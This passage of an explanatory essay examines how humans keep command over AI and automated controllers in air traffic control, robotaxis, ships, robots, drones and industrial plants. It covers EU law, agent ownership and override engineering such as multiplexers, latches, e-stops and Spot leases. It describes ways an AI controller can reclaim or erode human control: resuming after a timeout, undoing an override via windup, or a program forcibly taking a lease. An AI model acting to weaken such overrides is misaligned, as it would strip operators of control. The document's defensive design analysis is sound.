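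According to Tyburzy, Jameel and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design*, the human can take a flight back from DIRC, and DIRC can ask for approval or hand a flight over. Handovers from DIRC are awkward because they tend to happen when there is little time. Diedrich's student project at DLR, *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (2026), compared several ways of handing over in three situations: a conflict between aircraft, a partial system failure and a pilot's request to change altitude. Experts who rated prototypes in a workshop and an online questionnaire saw no advantage in having the human and DIRC share control of a single aircraft. Diedrich's recommendations include a countdown before the transfer and handing over both aircraft in a conflict at the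 same time.

Those findings come from expert opinion rather than live trials, but they support giving each aircraft a single controller. They also suggest that a single aircraft can be too small a node, because whoever has to keep two converging aircraft apart needs control of both.

#### Who answers for DIRC's flights?

The human controller is the natural choice for the responsible person, as the only person left in the sector. *Synergies in the Skies* notes that the European aviation regulator requires human supervision of such systems, but DLR gives the controller separate flights so that they do not spend their time supervising. For DIRC's flights, the controller is more like someone on call, who learns of a problem when DIRC reports it or when an aircraft comes near one of their own. If DIRC makes a mistake without detecting it, the controller may not notice either. The controller is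 then responsible for the result and has the authority to intervene, but is only partly able to do so.

Removing the second controller may make this worse, since a colleague at the next screen can catch mistakes. Providers have a strong financial incentive to remove that person. Engel and colleagues estimate that if DIRC took over 35% of the workload, European providers could save up to €560 million a year in staff costs.

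#### What the validation shows

DLR consulted air traffic controllers throughout the project. According to Bruder (2024), the project's scientific lead, DLR held a workshop in 2022 to collect controllers' requirements and two more in 2023 and 2024 to evaluate DIRC against them, with a validation study planned for autumn 2025. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that, in simulation, a human and DIRC together handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part and handled this traffic safely and efficiently.

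The result is striking if one person with DIRC can exceed the limit for a sector that normally has two. But neither announcement gives the number of controllers, the safety measurements or a comparison with two humans handling the same traffic. DLR also does not report how often the controllers took flights back from DIRC, or how long they needed. The figures measure capacity, so they are weak evidence of whether the human could override DIRC in time.

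In an earlier simulation, one controller could handle up to 80% of a sector's maximum traffic using a set of support tools that preceded DIRC. Engel and colleagues mistakenly credit this result to DIRC. The earlier tools created extra work of their own, so DLR developed a digital controller that could issue commands to aircraft itself.

### Do robotaxi assistants only give advice?

A robotaxi has no human in command. Nobody sits at the wheel, and there may be nobody watching that particular car remotely. When its software has low confidence about something, such as whether a traffic light is red or green, it sends the question to a remote assistant.

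The companies argue that the car makes the decisions, with advice from a remote assistant. Waymo wrote in a 2024 blog post that its driving software weighs remote staff's answers and stays in control of the car. An industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, wrote in 2023 that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task, or moment-to-moment driving). If that is right, assistants have little responsibility for safety, and regulators have less reason to treat them like drivers.

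Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, disagrees in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. He argues that whoever makes a decision has a duty to make it with reasonable care. The software requests help only when its confidence is too low to act. Either the answer changes what the car does, in which case the assistant contributed to the outcome, or it changes nothing and the request was pointless. He also rejects the consortium's distinction, because reading a traffic light is part of the driving task, even if it is not all of it.

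The companies could reply that the car checks each answer against its own sensors and can reject it. This reduces the assistant's influence but does not remove it. Suppose that assistants wrongly answer "green" 20 times in 10,000 calls and the software catches 15 of these mistakes. The other five cars drive through a red light because a person told them it was green. (The numbers are invented.)

Koopman thinks that arguing over whether to call someone a "driver" or an "assistant" misses most of what people do for these cars. He distinguishes six roles, each of which someone can fill on site or remotely. He uses "operator" more narrowly than others in this field, where the term can include someone who only supervises.

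| Role | What the person does | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one aspect of the machine | Steers the car from a remote desk |
| Supervisor | Watches continuously and intervenes without being asked | Monitors a test car with a stop button in reach |
| Decider | Answers when the system asks for a decision or approval | Identifies the colour of a traffic light |
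| Responder | Deals with an incident that the system cannot handle | Checks after a crash whether someone is under the car |
| Standby | Stays ready to take up another role | Waits for calls in a remote centre |
| Maintainer | Keeps the equipment fit for use | Decides whether a car with a fault warning can finish its trip |

A supervisor has to notice a problem, whereas a decider may rely on the car to send a query, so the decider's duty is narrower and covers only the particular answer. But one call can turn a decider into a responder. An assistant who receives the question "Is that light green?" has to identify a colour, but one who receives what is in effect "What do I do now?" has a larger duty, which is to work out a plan for a situation that the software has already failed to handle.

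Koopman's argument is stronger, though the companies are right that an assistant is not a driver. Someone who was helping another car ten seconds ago cannot be expected to notice a child running into the road. When no human is watching, the company that decided nobody needed to watch has to be responsible. Koopman calls treating the computer as "in charge" accountability laundering, because a computer is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. He wants manufacturers and operating companies to divide the liability between themselves, so that an injured person does not have to prove whether the human or the software was at fault.

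The closest equivalent to a ship's master would be a named fleet supervisor who can order one car, or all of them, off the road. That person could not prevent an individual collision, but could stop the cars after a second one ran a red light.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act splits the duty between the company that builds a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it.

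Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output and resist the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the user, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

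Neither article requires a single responsible person at each moment. A hospital could assign oversight of a system to a team of five and comply, even if none of them was watching on a given night. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and marine equipment largely to their own sectoral laws, so the articles do not apply to them directly. The articles matter more for systems such as hiring software and the safety components of electricity grids.

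These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

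### An owner for each software agent

A software agent, such as a program that books freight or changes code for a user, is harder to assign to one responsible person than a ship is. It has no fixed location, a company may run hundreds of them, and one agent can start others. An employee may set one up for a single project and then change jobs, while the agent keeps its access to the company's accounts.

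Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should make humans meaningfully accountable for their agents and allocate responsibilities among those involved, inside and outside the organisation.

Allocating responsibilities is useful, but a list of departments can have the same weakness as the hospital's team of five. A stricter rule would follow the one for ships and give every agent one named owner at a time. An agent that starts another would pass on its owner's name, so every agent could be traced to a person. The company can enforce this through access rights, for example by making an agent's permission to use the accounts expire every month unless its owner renews it. An agent whose owner has left would then lose access within a month. The owner also needs a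 way to stop the agent before its permission expires, for example to halt a payment.

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to naming one human is that it creates someone to blame, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology, despite having had little control over it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

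A more recent case partly fits her description. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had working controls and a clear duty to watch the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had relied on one person for a task that people do badly, and had removed a safeguard that might have helped her.

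The MASS Code could produce the same result at sea. After a collision, a lawyer could hold the master to the line about always being "able and prepared" to take over, even if the master had only ten seconds to act. Koopman raises a similar concern about robotaxis. He thinks people should be accountable for carrying out their roles reasonably, but that it is unjust to make them scapegoats for an operation that was unsafe from the start.

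Leaving the name off would not solve this, because investigators would still find someone to blame, and in the meantime nobody would have been looking after the node. Separating two meanings of "responsible" helps more. One person should have the duty to act, because two people with the same duty may each wait for the other. Several parties can share the liability if things go wrong, including those who chose the software and the number of nodes per person. IMO partly does this in the Code, under which companies that develop, deploy or operate the software should be accountable for its performance. The ship should also log enough data to reconstruct the remote operation and the automated decisions, which may help a master prove that the warning came too late.

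Another protection is to let people refuse a node. If a controller can say "I can't take a third ship tonight" without being punished, their acceptance of the other two is voluntary. If they cannot refuse, the company has chosen the workload and should answer for it. Managers will not always like this, because such systems are often meant to give each person more to look after.

### A worked example: five nodes at a shift change

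An imaginary shore centre operates three uncrewed cargo ships, a survey drone and a software agent that books berths. Ana and Carl work the day shift. Ben and Dina take over at 18:00, when the centre's software automatically moves the ships' controls to their desks.

That evening, ship B is entering port at 18:00. Ana knows the local traffic and offers to keep control of the ship until it has docked. Ben agrees, but neither tells the software. Carl also keeps control of the drone until it lands at 18:10, and the software leaves the controls with him because it reassigns only ships automatically.

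| Node | Responsible until 18:00 | Responsible 18:00–18:10 | Has the controls 18:00–18:10 | Responsible after 18:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship A, open sea | Ana | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Ship B, entering port | Ana | **Ana** | **Ben** | Ben |
| Ship C, at anchor | Carl | Dina | Dina | Dina |
| Survey drone | Carl | Carl | Carl | Dina |
| Berth-booking agent | Carl | Carl | Carl | **Nobody** |

The first gap occurs on ship B at 18:00, when Ana is responsible for the ship but can no longer steer it. Ben can steer it but believes that Ana is doing so. If a ferry pulls out at 18:04, Ana's controls will have no effect, and Ben may be looking at ship A.

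The software has followed IMO's transfer rules in a narrow sense. Only one desk has control of ship B, the screens correctly show which one, and the ship was never without a working set of controls. But command stayed with Ana when control moved to Ben, which breaks the separate rule that the master should have the means to intervene. The centre can fix this by moving both to Ben in a single step, only after he confirms that he understands the situation and accepts the ship. Until then, Ana keeps both, even if her shift has ended.

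The second gap is harder to notice. When Carl goes home at 18:10, nobody has taken over the booking agent, because the handover list covers only things that move. The agent keeps booking berths all night. If it reserves the wrong one for ship B, the port will ring a centre where no one knows that the agent exists or how to stop it. The centre should list everything that currently has permission to act, not just the vehicles on the wall display. It can also prevent Carl from signing off while he is the only person named for a node. Because he cannot stay all night, a duty manager has to be available to take over the agent or switch it off.

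## Making the human command win over the AI command

While Ben steers ship B, the AI controller keeps calculating its own steering orders, perhaps ten every second. Naming him as the person responsible for the ship does not stop those orders from reaching the rudder, so an arbitration mechanism on board has to discard them. Its design determines whether Ben keeps control for the whole takeover or only while he is moving the controls.

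### How a priority multiplexer chooses

Many wheeled robots use a *priority multiplexer*, a program that receives commands from several sources and passes on commands from only one of them. A common example is twist_mux, an open-source package for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a toolkit for writing robot software. It is more than ten years old but still maintained, and ROS Index's *twist_mux* lists a release from March 2026.

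As the ROS Wiki explains, an engineer gives each source a rank from 0 to 255 and a timeout, which is how long the source may stay silent before twist_mux ignores it. The engineer can also define locks. A lock is an on/off signal with a rank of its own, and while it is on, it silences every source ranked below it. Each time a command arrives, twist_mux makes three checks:

1. Has the source timed out?
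2. Is a lock with a higher rank switched on?
3. Is another source with a higher rank still active?

If every answer is no, the command goes to the motors unchanged. The checks take less than a millisecond, so arbitration adds practically no delay for the operator.

Suppose a warehouse robot takes commands from navigation software at rank 10 and a joystick at rank 100, each with a 0.5-second timeout, and has a stop lock at rank 255. The ranks and timeouts of the two command sources come from the sample configuration on the ROS Wiki, but the stop lock and the events below are invented. The navigation software sends "drive forward at 1 m/s" every 0.1 seconds. The joystick sends commands only while the operator holds down a button, plus one "stop" when they let go. The motors stop if they receive no new command for 0.5 seconds, as on the robots described in PAL Robotics' *Teleop*.

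| Time | Event | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Only the navigation software is sending | Drives forward |
| 2.0 s | The operator sees a fallen box and steers with the joystick | Follows the joystick |
| 4.0 s | The operator lets go to study the camera picture | Stops |
| 4.5 s | The joystick reaches its timeout | Stands still |
| 4.6 s | The next navigation command arrives, and no active source outranks it | **Drives forward** |
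| 5.0 s | The operator switches on the stop lock, just before another navigation command arrives | Keeps driving on the command from 4.9 s |
| 5.4 s | The command from 4.9 s expires | Stops |
| 7.0 s | The operator switches off the stop lock | **Drives forward** |

The problem occurs at 4.6 seconds. The operator let go to think, but twist_mux cannot distinguish a pause from the end of an intervention. After half a second without an operator command, it lets the AI resume. The robot then travels up to 80 centimetres before it stops again, possibly into the box.

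This behavior is by design, and other multiplexers work the same way. *cmd_vel_mux Documentation* (Santos Simon, 2014) describes an older one that also drops a source after a set period of silence. The newer *twist_mux_controller* (ROS Index) has an example timeout of only 0.2 seconds, which gives the operator even less time to pause. A short timeout keeps a robot from obeying a joystick that has lost its connection, but it is a mistake to use the same timer to return control to the AI.

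### A latch that keeps the AI waiting

The remedy is a *latch*, a switch that stays on until somebody deliberately turns it off. An engineer can build one with a small program that turns on a lock at rank 100 as soon as the operator uses the joystick. The lock blocks commands from the navigation software, at rank 10, but not from the joystick, because a lock affects only the sources ranked below it.

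With the latch in place, the first four seconds are the same. The joystick still times out at 4.5 seconds, and a navigation command still arrives at 4.6 seconds, but twist_mux discards it. The operator's first touch now takes control from the AI until the operator presses a "resume" button, and the robot stands still until then, however long that takes.

Twist_mux comes with most of the parts for this latch. Its sample configuration includes a "pause" lock at rank 100, and PAL Robotics' *joystick_relay* describes a companion program with an interface for enabling and disabling the joystick. But someone still has to connect them so that the latch engages automatically. If the operator must remember to press "pause" first, anyone who grabs the joystick in a hurry can still run into the same problem.

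twist_mux ignores a source that stops sending messages, but it switches a lock on when the lock's messages stop for longer than its timeout, because the program sending them may have crashed. Engineers can disable this by setting the lock's timeout to zero, as the sample configuration does for both of its locks. If the program behind the stop button then crashes while the lock is off, pressing the button does nothing. A safer latch repeats its state several times a second and has a timeout, so that a crash stops the robot.

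Standing still suits a warehouse robot but not every machine. If the operator of a latched ship loses the satellite link, the AI controller stays locked out and nobody is steering. The latch therefore needs an exception that puts the machine in a fallback state rather than returning it to whatever the AI was doing before. The open-source drone autopilot PX4 works roughly like this. According to PX4's *Parameter Reference*, a drone under manual control keeps using the last stick position for 0.5 seconds after the signal stops. By default, it then enters Return mode instead of resuming its earlier mission. In this mode, a multicopter (a drone with several rotors) climbs to a safe height, flies home and lands.

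### Detecting an override from the controls

A dedicated button is a clear way to trigger the latch, but a frightened person usually grabs the controls instead. Many systems therefore treat a large enough movement of the stick, wheel or pedal as a signal that the person is taking over.

If a multicopter pilot moves the sticks by more than 30% during automatic flight, the PX4 autopilot software immediately switches the drone to Position mode, or to a simpler mode if the drone does not know its position. In Position mode the pilot flies by hand, and the drone brakes and hovers when they release the sticks. The switch latches, so the pilot can let go to think without resuming the mission.

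The 30% is only the default, and users can choose anything from 5% to 80%. A low threshold means more accidental overrides, while a high one means that the autopilot ignores more deliberate ones. Suppose a thumb resting on the stick moves it by up to 10%, an accidental knock moves it by 25%, and pilots who want to take over push it by between 20% and 100%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | Resting thumb | Knock | Gentle push of 20% | Hard push of 100% |
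|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Takes over by accident | Takes over by accident | Takes over | Takes over |
| 15% | Ignored | Takes over by accident | Takes over | Takes over |
| 30% | Ignored | Ignored | **Missed** | Takes over |
| 80% | Ignored | Ignored | **Missed** | Takes over |

No threshold can separate every accidental knock from every deliberate push, because some knocks are harder than some pushes. Requiring the push to last for, say, 0.2 seconds would filter out many knocks, but it would delay every real override by 0.2 seconds. The threshold itself adds little delay. If a pilot takes 0.2 seconds to push the stick all the way at a steady speed, the stick passes 30% of its travel after 0.06 seconds.

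The right override threshold depends on what the machine does after an accidental override. A multicopter that wrongly switches to Position mode just hovers, so the threshold can be fairly low. If a car on a motorway hands over the steering because the driver's knee touched the wheel, nobody may be steering. A missed override can be equally dangerous, since an operator who gets no response may conclude that the controls are broken, as the crew of HMNZS Manawanui did. A display or sound that immediately confirms who has control helps with both kinds of mistake.

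The exceptions in PX4 matter more than the exact percentage. PX4 ignores stick movements during autonomous fixed-wing flight, so the pilot has to change the flight mode first. The stick override also does not work while a multicopter is responding to a critically low battery. It is off by default in *offboard mode*, in which software outside the autopilot flies the drone. A developer who connects a learned AI controller to PX4 would probably use this mode. PX4's *Offboard Control* tells developers to set up the stick override before they start. If they skip this step, the pilot cannot take over just by moving the sticks.

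### Switching versus blending

So far, the machine has obeyed either the human or the AI. The alternative is *blending*, in which it follows a weighted average of the two:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{human}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{AI}}$$

Here $u$ is the command that reaches the machine, and $\alpha$ is the human's share, between 0 and 1. Switching is the special case in which $\alpha$ is always 0 or 1.

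Blending human and AI commands can make driving or steering smoother. An AI controller with a small share of control can damp an operator's shaky corrections, and control does not shift suddenly between them. Blending works well as long as the operator's and the AI's commands serve roughly the same goal.

Averaging the operator's and the AI's commands works badly when they disagree, which is when an override matters. Suppose a ship is heading straight for a rock. The operator orders 20 degrees of left rudder, the AI controller orders 20 degrees of right rudder, and the system weights the two orders equally. Either order would clear the rock, but their average is zero, so the ship hits it.

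The operator could try to compensate by ordering more rudder. To get 20 degrees of left rudder they would need to order 60, because half of 60 minus half of 20 is 20. But a typical rudder turns only about 35 degrees, so the most they can get is:

$$0.5 \times 35 - 0.5 \times 20 = 7.5 \text{ degrees}$$

The operator has lost most of their control authority, although the screen may still show them in command. Giving the human's command a larger share helps, but the AI controller can still weaken that command unless its share is 1.

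The stiffened steering wheel that Inagaki and Sheridan call soft protection blends the driver's and the system's inputs through the control itself, so the driver can feel the resistance and overcome it. When software blends the inputs instead, an operator with a joystick sees only that the ship is turning less than expected, and may not know why.

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites an analysis of 370 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were more common in decisions than in creative work. This gives some further reason for caution about blending, but the evidence is weak because the analysis covers collaboration of all kinds and did not test blended steering. The rudder arithmetic is a better reason not to rely on blending for overrides.

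A system can blend the human and AI commands while they are close together, then set the human's share to 1 if they diverge or if the operator pushes past the override threshold. The share stays at 1 until a handover. This design gives the operator smooth assistance in ordinary operation, and the AI controller has no influence over the override.

### Handing control back without a jolt

Switching between the two commands can also cause a jump when they are far apart. If the human has left a valve 40% open and the AI controller's command is 60%, a sudden switch can shake the pipes or disrupt the process. Engineers call a transfer without such a jump *bumpless*.

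Much industrial equipment uses a *proportional-integral controller*, which combines a reaction to the present error with a memory of past errors:

$$u = K_p\,e + I$$

The error $e$ is the gap between the measured value and the target. $K_p$ sets how strongly the controller reacts to it, and the integral term $I$ builds up for as long as the error persists. Suppose this controller opens a cooling valve in a building that is 5 degrees too warm. With $K_p = 2$, $e = 5$ and $I = 50$, it asks for:

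$$u = 2 \times 5 + 50 = 60\%$$

The operator has meanwhile set the valve to 40% by hand. To take over at 40%, the controller has to start with a different integral term:

$$I = 40 - 2 \times 5 = 30$$

The output is now 10 + 30 = 40%, and the valve does not move at the moment of transfer.

If nobody resets the integral term, the jump can grow while the human is in control. As long as the building is still too warm, the controller keeps adding to $I$, even though its commands have no effect. If it adds 0.1 points per second for each degree of error, $I$ rises by 30 points in a minute, from 50 to 80. When the controller regained control, it would open the valve from 40% to 90%. Engineers call this buildup *windup*. The usual fix is to recalculate $I$ continuously from the human's setting, so that the controller can take over at the current position at any time.

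Even after a smooth transfer, the AI controller can reverse the operator's change. In this example the building is still 5 degrees too warm, so $I$ rises by 0.5 points per second. If the error stays the same, the valve will be back at 60% after 40 seconds. That may be fine if the operator was only testing the valve. But if they had closed it to 40% because the pipe was vibrating, the controller has quietly undone their override, somewhat as MCAS kept moving the stabiliser back after the pilots had corrected it. The operator needs a way to give an instruction that stays in force after the handover, such as "never open this valve beyond 45%".

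A learned controller may not have an integral term to reset. One solution is to have it set the target temperature while an ordinary proportional-integral controller operates the valve. Another is to limit how fast the output may change. At 2 percentage points per second, going from 40% to 60% would take 10 seconds, long enough for an attentive operator to intervene.

Transfers of control to the human need different treatment. The operator's lever may be at 10% while the AI controller is holding the valve at 60%. In a planned handover, the system can wait until the operator has moved the lever to match, or a motor can move it for them. In an emergency, the system should not wait, because the operator may want the valve to jump straight to 10%. If a designer fades in every takeover over five seconds for comfort, the AI controller keeps partial control for five seconds after the operator has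 decided that it is making a mistake.

### Keeping the override off the AI's computer

Ranks, latches and thresholds are all software. If they run on the same computer as the AI controller, the override is not independent in the sense of the MASS Code. Even if the computer does not freeze, the AI controller may use so much processing power that the operator's command arrives late.

A multiplexer also has to be the only route to the motors, because it cannot rank commands that a program sends to them directly. PAL Robotics strongly discourages bypassing the multiplexer, and the motor controllers on its robots check the time stamp on each command so that they do not carry out old ones. The robot maker Husarion has moved the multiplexer into the motor controller, where manual commands have the highest priority and commands from unknown sources the lowest. Husarion says it did this for speed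 and reliability, but the move also leaves fewer ways to bypass the ranking.

Drones often separate the AI from the autopilot more clearly. The AI controller can run on a *companion computer*, while the autopilot runs on its own board and keeps the drone stable. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* requires the outside software to send a signal at least twice a second, and the autopilot accepts the software's commands only after receiving this signal for more than a second. If the signal stops, the autopilot takes back control, by default switching to Position mode after one second. In Offboard mode, the radio sticks do not steer the drone, but the pilot can still change modes by radio, and that command bypasses the companion computer.

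The signal proves only that the outside software is still sending. If an AI controller gets stuck and twice a second orders the drone to fly into a wall, it still passes the test. The signal protects against a software crash but not against a bad decision. The pilot still needs the mode switch to override a bad decision.

The autopilot can fail too. On fixed-wing aircraft, PX4's Manual mode sends the pilot's stick movements through a separate safety processor instead of the main one, so the pilot keeps control of the throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder even if the main software fails. This is the hardest mode to fly because nothing stabilises the aircraft. Independent paths usually have this drawback, since bypassing the computer also removes its help, so operators have to practise using them.

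The override should also have its own power, wiring and communications. Two computers that share a battery can fail together, as can a control link and an emergency link that use the same satellite antenna. Designers can check for such weaknesses by asking, for every component between the operator's hand and the machine, what happens to the override if that component fails.

### Emergency stops

Factories have long had a red emergency-stop button, an override that does not depend on the control software. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three ways to stop a machine under IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which Europe has adopted as EN 60204-1.

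| Stop category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power at once and comes to rest without control | Off |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then loses power | Off |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control | On |

Category 0 depends on the fewest components, but it is not always the quickest way to stop. A heavy machine may coast after losing power, when it could have used its motors to brake. On one family of industrial robots, according to ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a category 1 stop uses the motors as brakes and cuts their power after about one second. The power goes off whether or not the braking has worked. An AI controller that failed to brake could therefore keep driving the motors for at most that one second.

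ISO 13850, the standard that IEC (2016) names for emergency stops, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the motors powered, so a faulty command could restart them. The stop lock in the warehouse example has the same weakness, since it blocks commands without cutting power to the motors. It also does nothing if the multiplexer has frozen. A robot therefore needs a separate emergency stop. In Clearpath Robotics' *Platform API*, for instance, a microcontroller rather than the multiplexer reports whether the emergency stop is on.

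The rules for resetting a stop would also have prevented the second surprise in the warehouse, when the robot drove off at 7.0 seconds. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, which a later edition has replaced. Under the 2006 edition, a stop has to remain in effect until somebody resets it by hand at the place where it was triggered. The reset must only permit a restart, not cause one. The person who resets the stop can then probably see whether anyone is still inside the machine, and restarting it takes a separate decision.

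Cutting the power blocks the AI's actions but does not give the operator control of the machine. That is usually enough for a robot arm, but a drone that loses power to its motors falls, and a ship that loses its engine near a reef may drift onto it. On such machines, the independent path should lead to manual control or a tested fallback state, and a button that cuts the power should be a last resort.

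### Google's cooling controller and what followed

Google's data centre cooling system, an early case of AI control of industrial equipment, combined several of these safeguards. According to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), it began in 2016, when DeepMind and Google built an AI that recommended energy-saving settings for fans, pumps and chillers, which staff could approve or reject. The recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

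In 2018, Google let the AI carry out its choices directly at several data centres, while operators supervised it. According to Cooling Post, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one that uses the least energy within a set of safety limits. The AI runs in the cloud and sends its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks the choice before carrying it out.

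The local system sits between the AI and the fans, like a multiplexer, but unlike twist_mux it also checks the content of the commands. If the connection to the cloud fails, the local system can still run the cooling. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reports that a human can also take over if an action seems too risky. ITOps Times lists eight safety mechanisms in all.

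The operators' exit from AI control was valuable because they could return to the conventional rules that had cooled the building before, without having to set every fan by hand. Cooling also leaves time for an override, since a building warms up slowly and the AI acted only once every five minutes. The case provides little evidence on whether a similar exit would work on a machine that needs a decision every second.

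Later industrial systems have not always had such a convenient fallback. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that an AI controller had run part of a chemical distillation plant for 35 days, and the plant later adopted it for regular use. Conventional automatic control had not coped with this task, so experienced staff had been adjusting the valves by hand. If the AI controller is switched off, someone who knows how to do the job has to take over, so the override works only as long as the plant still employs such people and they stay in practice.

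Electricity grid companies have moved more cautiously. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. It gives the human operators evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. They still make the decision, so there is no AI command to override. This suits a network where a wrong switching action can black out a region within seconds, but it gives up the speed of direct AI control.

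## Logging in to take control and handing it over

The joysticks, latches and stop buttons described so far work for whoever uses them. That may be enough in a warehouse, where the person has to be nearby. A ship or car that accepts commands over a network also needs to check who is sending them, because an intruder's commands would outrank the AI controller's just as an operator's do. Many remote systems therefore use *login-based takeover*, in which an operator signs in and claims control from the AI controller.

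### Six states from login to release

Signing in and taking control should be separate steps. If they were the same, a colleague who signed in to look at a camera picture would cut off the AI controller in the middle of a turn. A sensible design has six states, shown here for Ben and one of his ships:

| State | What the system checks | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI in control | The AI controller is working and conditions are within its limits | "AI steering", and the next manoeuvre |
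| Operator identified | Who Ben is, and whether he may control this ship | Ben's name, but still "AI steering" |
| Control claimed | Whether anyone else has control, and whether Ben's link and controls work | The current holder, and what the ship is doing |
| AI commands blocked | No AI command can reach the rudder | "AI blocked, waiting for Ben", with a countdown |
| Operator confirmed | Ben has moved the controls or pressed "confirm" | "Ben steering", on every screen |
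| Control returned | Ben has released control deliberately, and the AI controller is ready | "AI steering", and the plan it will follow |

The riskiest moment comes after the system blocks the AI controller and before Ben starts steering. A robot can stand still and a ship on open water can hold its course, but a car in a bend can do neither. The system should therefore check Ben's link before it blocks anything, and it needs a set response if the countdown runs out. In an emergency, an operator who has already signed in should be able to claim, block and confirm in one movement by grabbing the controls.

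### How Spot decides who is in control

To control Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, a person or program first signs in with a username and password and receives a session token, a temporary digital pass, as the company's *Networking* explains. Before moving the robot, the token holder must also synchronise the clocks, acquire a lease, keep a software stop active and switch on the motors, according to the company's *Robot Services*.

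A *lease* is an exclusive, temporary right to control the whole robot or only its legs, arm or gripper. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* allows only one owner at a time for each part. Anyone signed in can view the camera images without a lease, so a supervisor can watch without interfering. An operator who hurriedly claims just the arm could leave a program controlling the legs.

The robot tells current owners from former ones by number. Each new lease has a higher number than the last, and every command carries its sender's number. Suppose a patrol program holds lease 6 when an operator sees the robot heading for a wet floor:

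1. The operator's tablet takes the lease by force, and the robot issues number 7.
2. The patrol program, which has not yet registered the change, sends "walk forward" with number 6.
3. The robot rejects the command, and its reply identifies the new owner.
4. The operator steers the robot away with number 7.

A command delayed by the network fails in the same way, because it still carries the old number. The operator also displaces any software working for the patrol program. If the program has delegated to a navigation service, that service's commands carry a number such as [6, 1], which ranks below 7 because the robot compares the first digit before any others.

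#### A lease does not favour humans

Spot's lease rule guarantees that one party has control, but not that a human can keep it. The robot accepts commands from the holder of the newest lease, whether that is a person or a program. In an example from Boston Dynamics, a program takes the lease from the operator's tablet, and the robot rejects the tablet's next command.

Boston Dynamics provides two ways to claim control. An ordinary request succeeds only if the lease has no active owner. A forced request displaces the owner, and the company reserves it for a human who knows what they are taking control from. Developers do not always follow this rule. UW Robot Learning's 2021 university tutorial, *Sending Commands to Boston Dynamics Spot*, includes the forced request in its routine start-up steps. The drone and robot software company DroneDeploy has a function called "acquire" that takes the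 lease by force if someone else holds it. Boston Dynamics' own "acquire" function fails in that situation, so a developer who confused the two could accidentally take control from an operator.

A company that wants humans to have priority has to add that rule itself. The simplest version lets AI programs make only ordinary requests. But a program that repeats its request every second will regain the robot as soon as the operator's lease lapses. The system therefore also needs a latch like the one for the warehouse robot, so that no program can get the lease until a human deliberately releases it.

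#### A stop signal that must stay alive

Spot's software stop works separately from the lease, so the person with the stop button need not be the one driving. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, one or more stop programs must check in with the robot at set intervals. If any of them misses its deadline, the robot cuts power to its motors. At each check-in, the program must send back a number it received from the robot with all the binary digits flipped, so a program that keeps repeating an old message fails the check.

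The stop program can also stop the robot, either by cutting the power at once, which makes the robot drop, or by letting it halt and sit down before the power is cut. Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* supplies a small example program with a red STOP button. The operator starts the program beforehand, so pressing the button requires no login.

This protection has been optional since release 3.3. Before that, Spot would not power its motors unless someone had set up the stop service. A team that builds its own control program therefore has to check that the stop exists. Each additional stop program also adds a link that can fail and bring the robot down.

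### When two operators claim the same machine

If Ana and Ben both try to steer Spot with ordinary requests, whoever asks first gets the lease and the other gets an error because it is already claimed. If they use forced requests, the latest request takes the lease, so Ana could take control with lease 7, lose it to Ben's lease 8, and take it back with lease 9. The robot obeys only one of them at a time, but it may lurch left and right as they compete.

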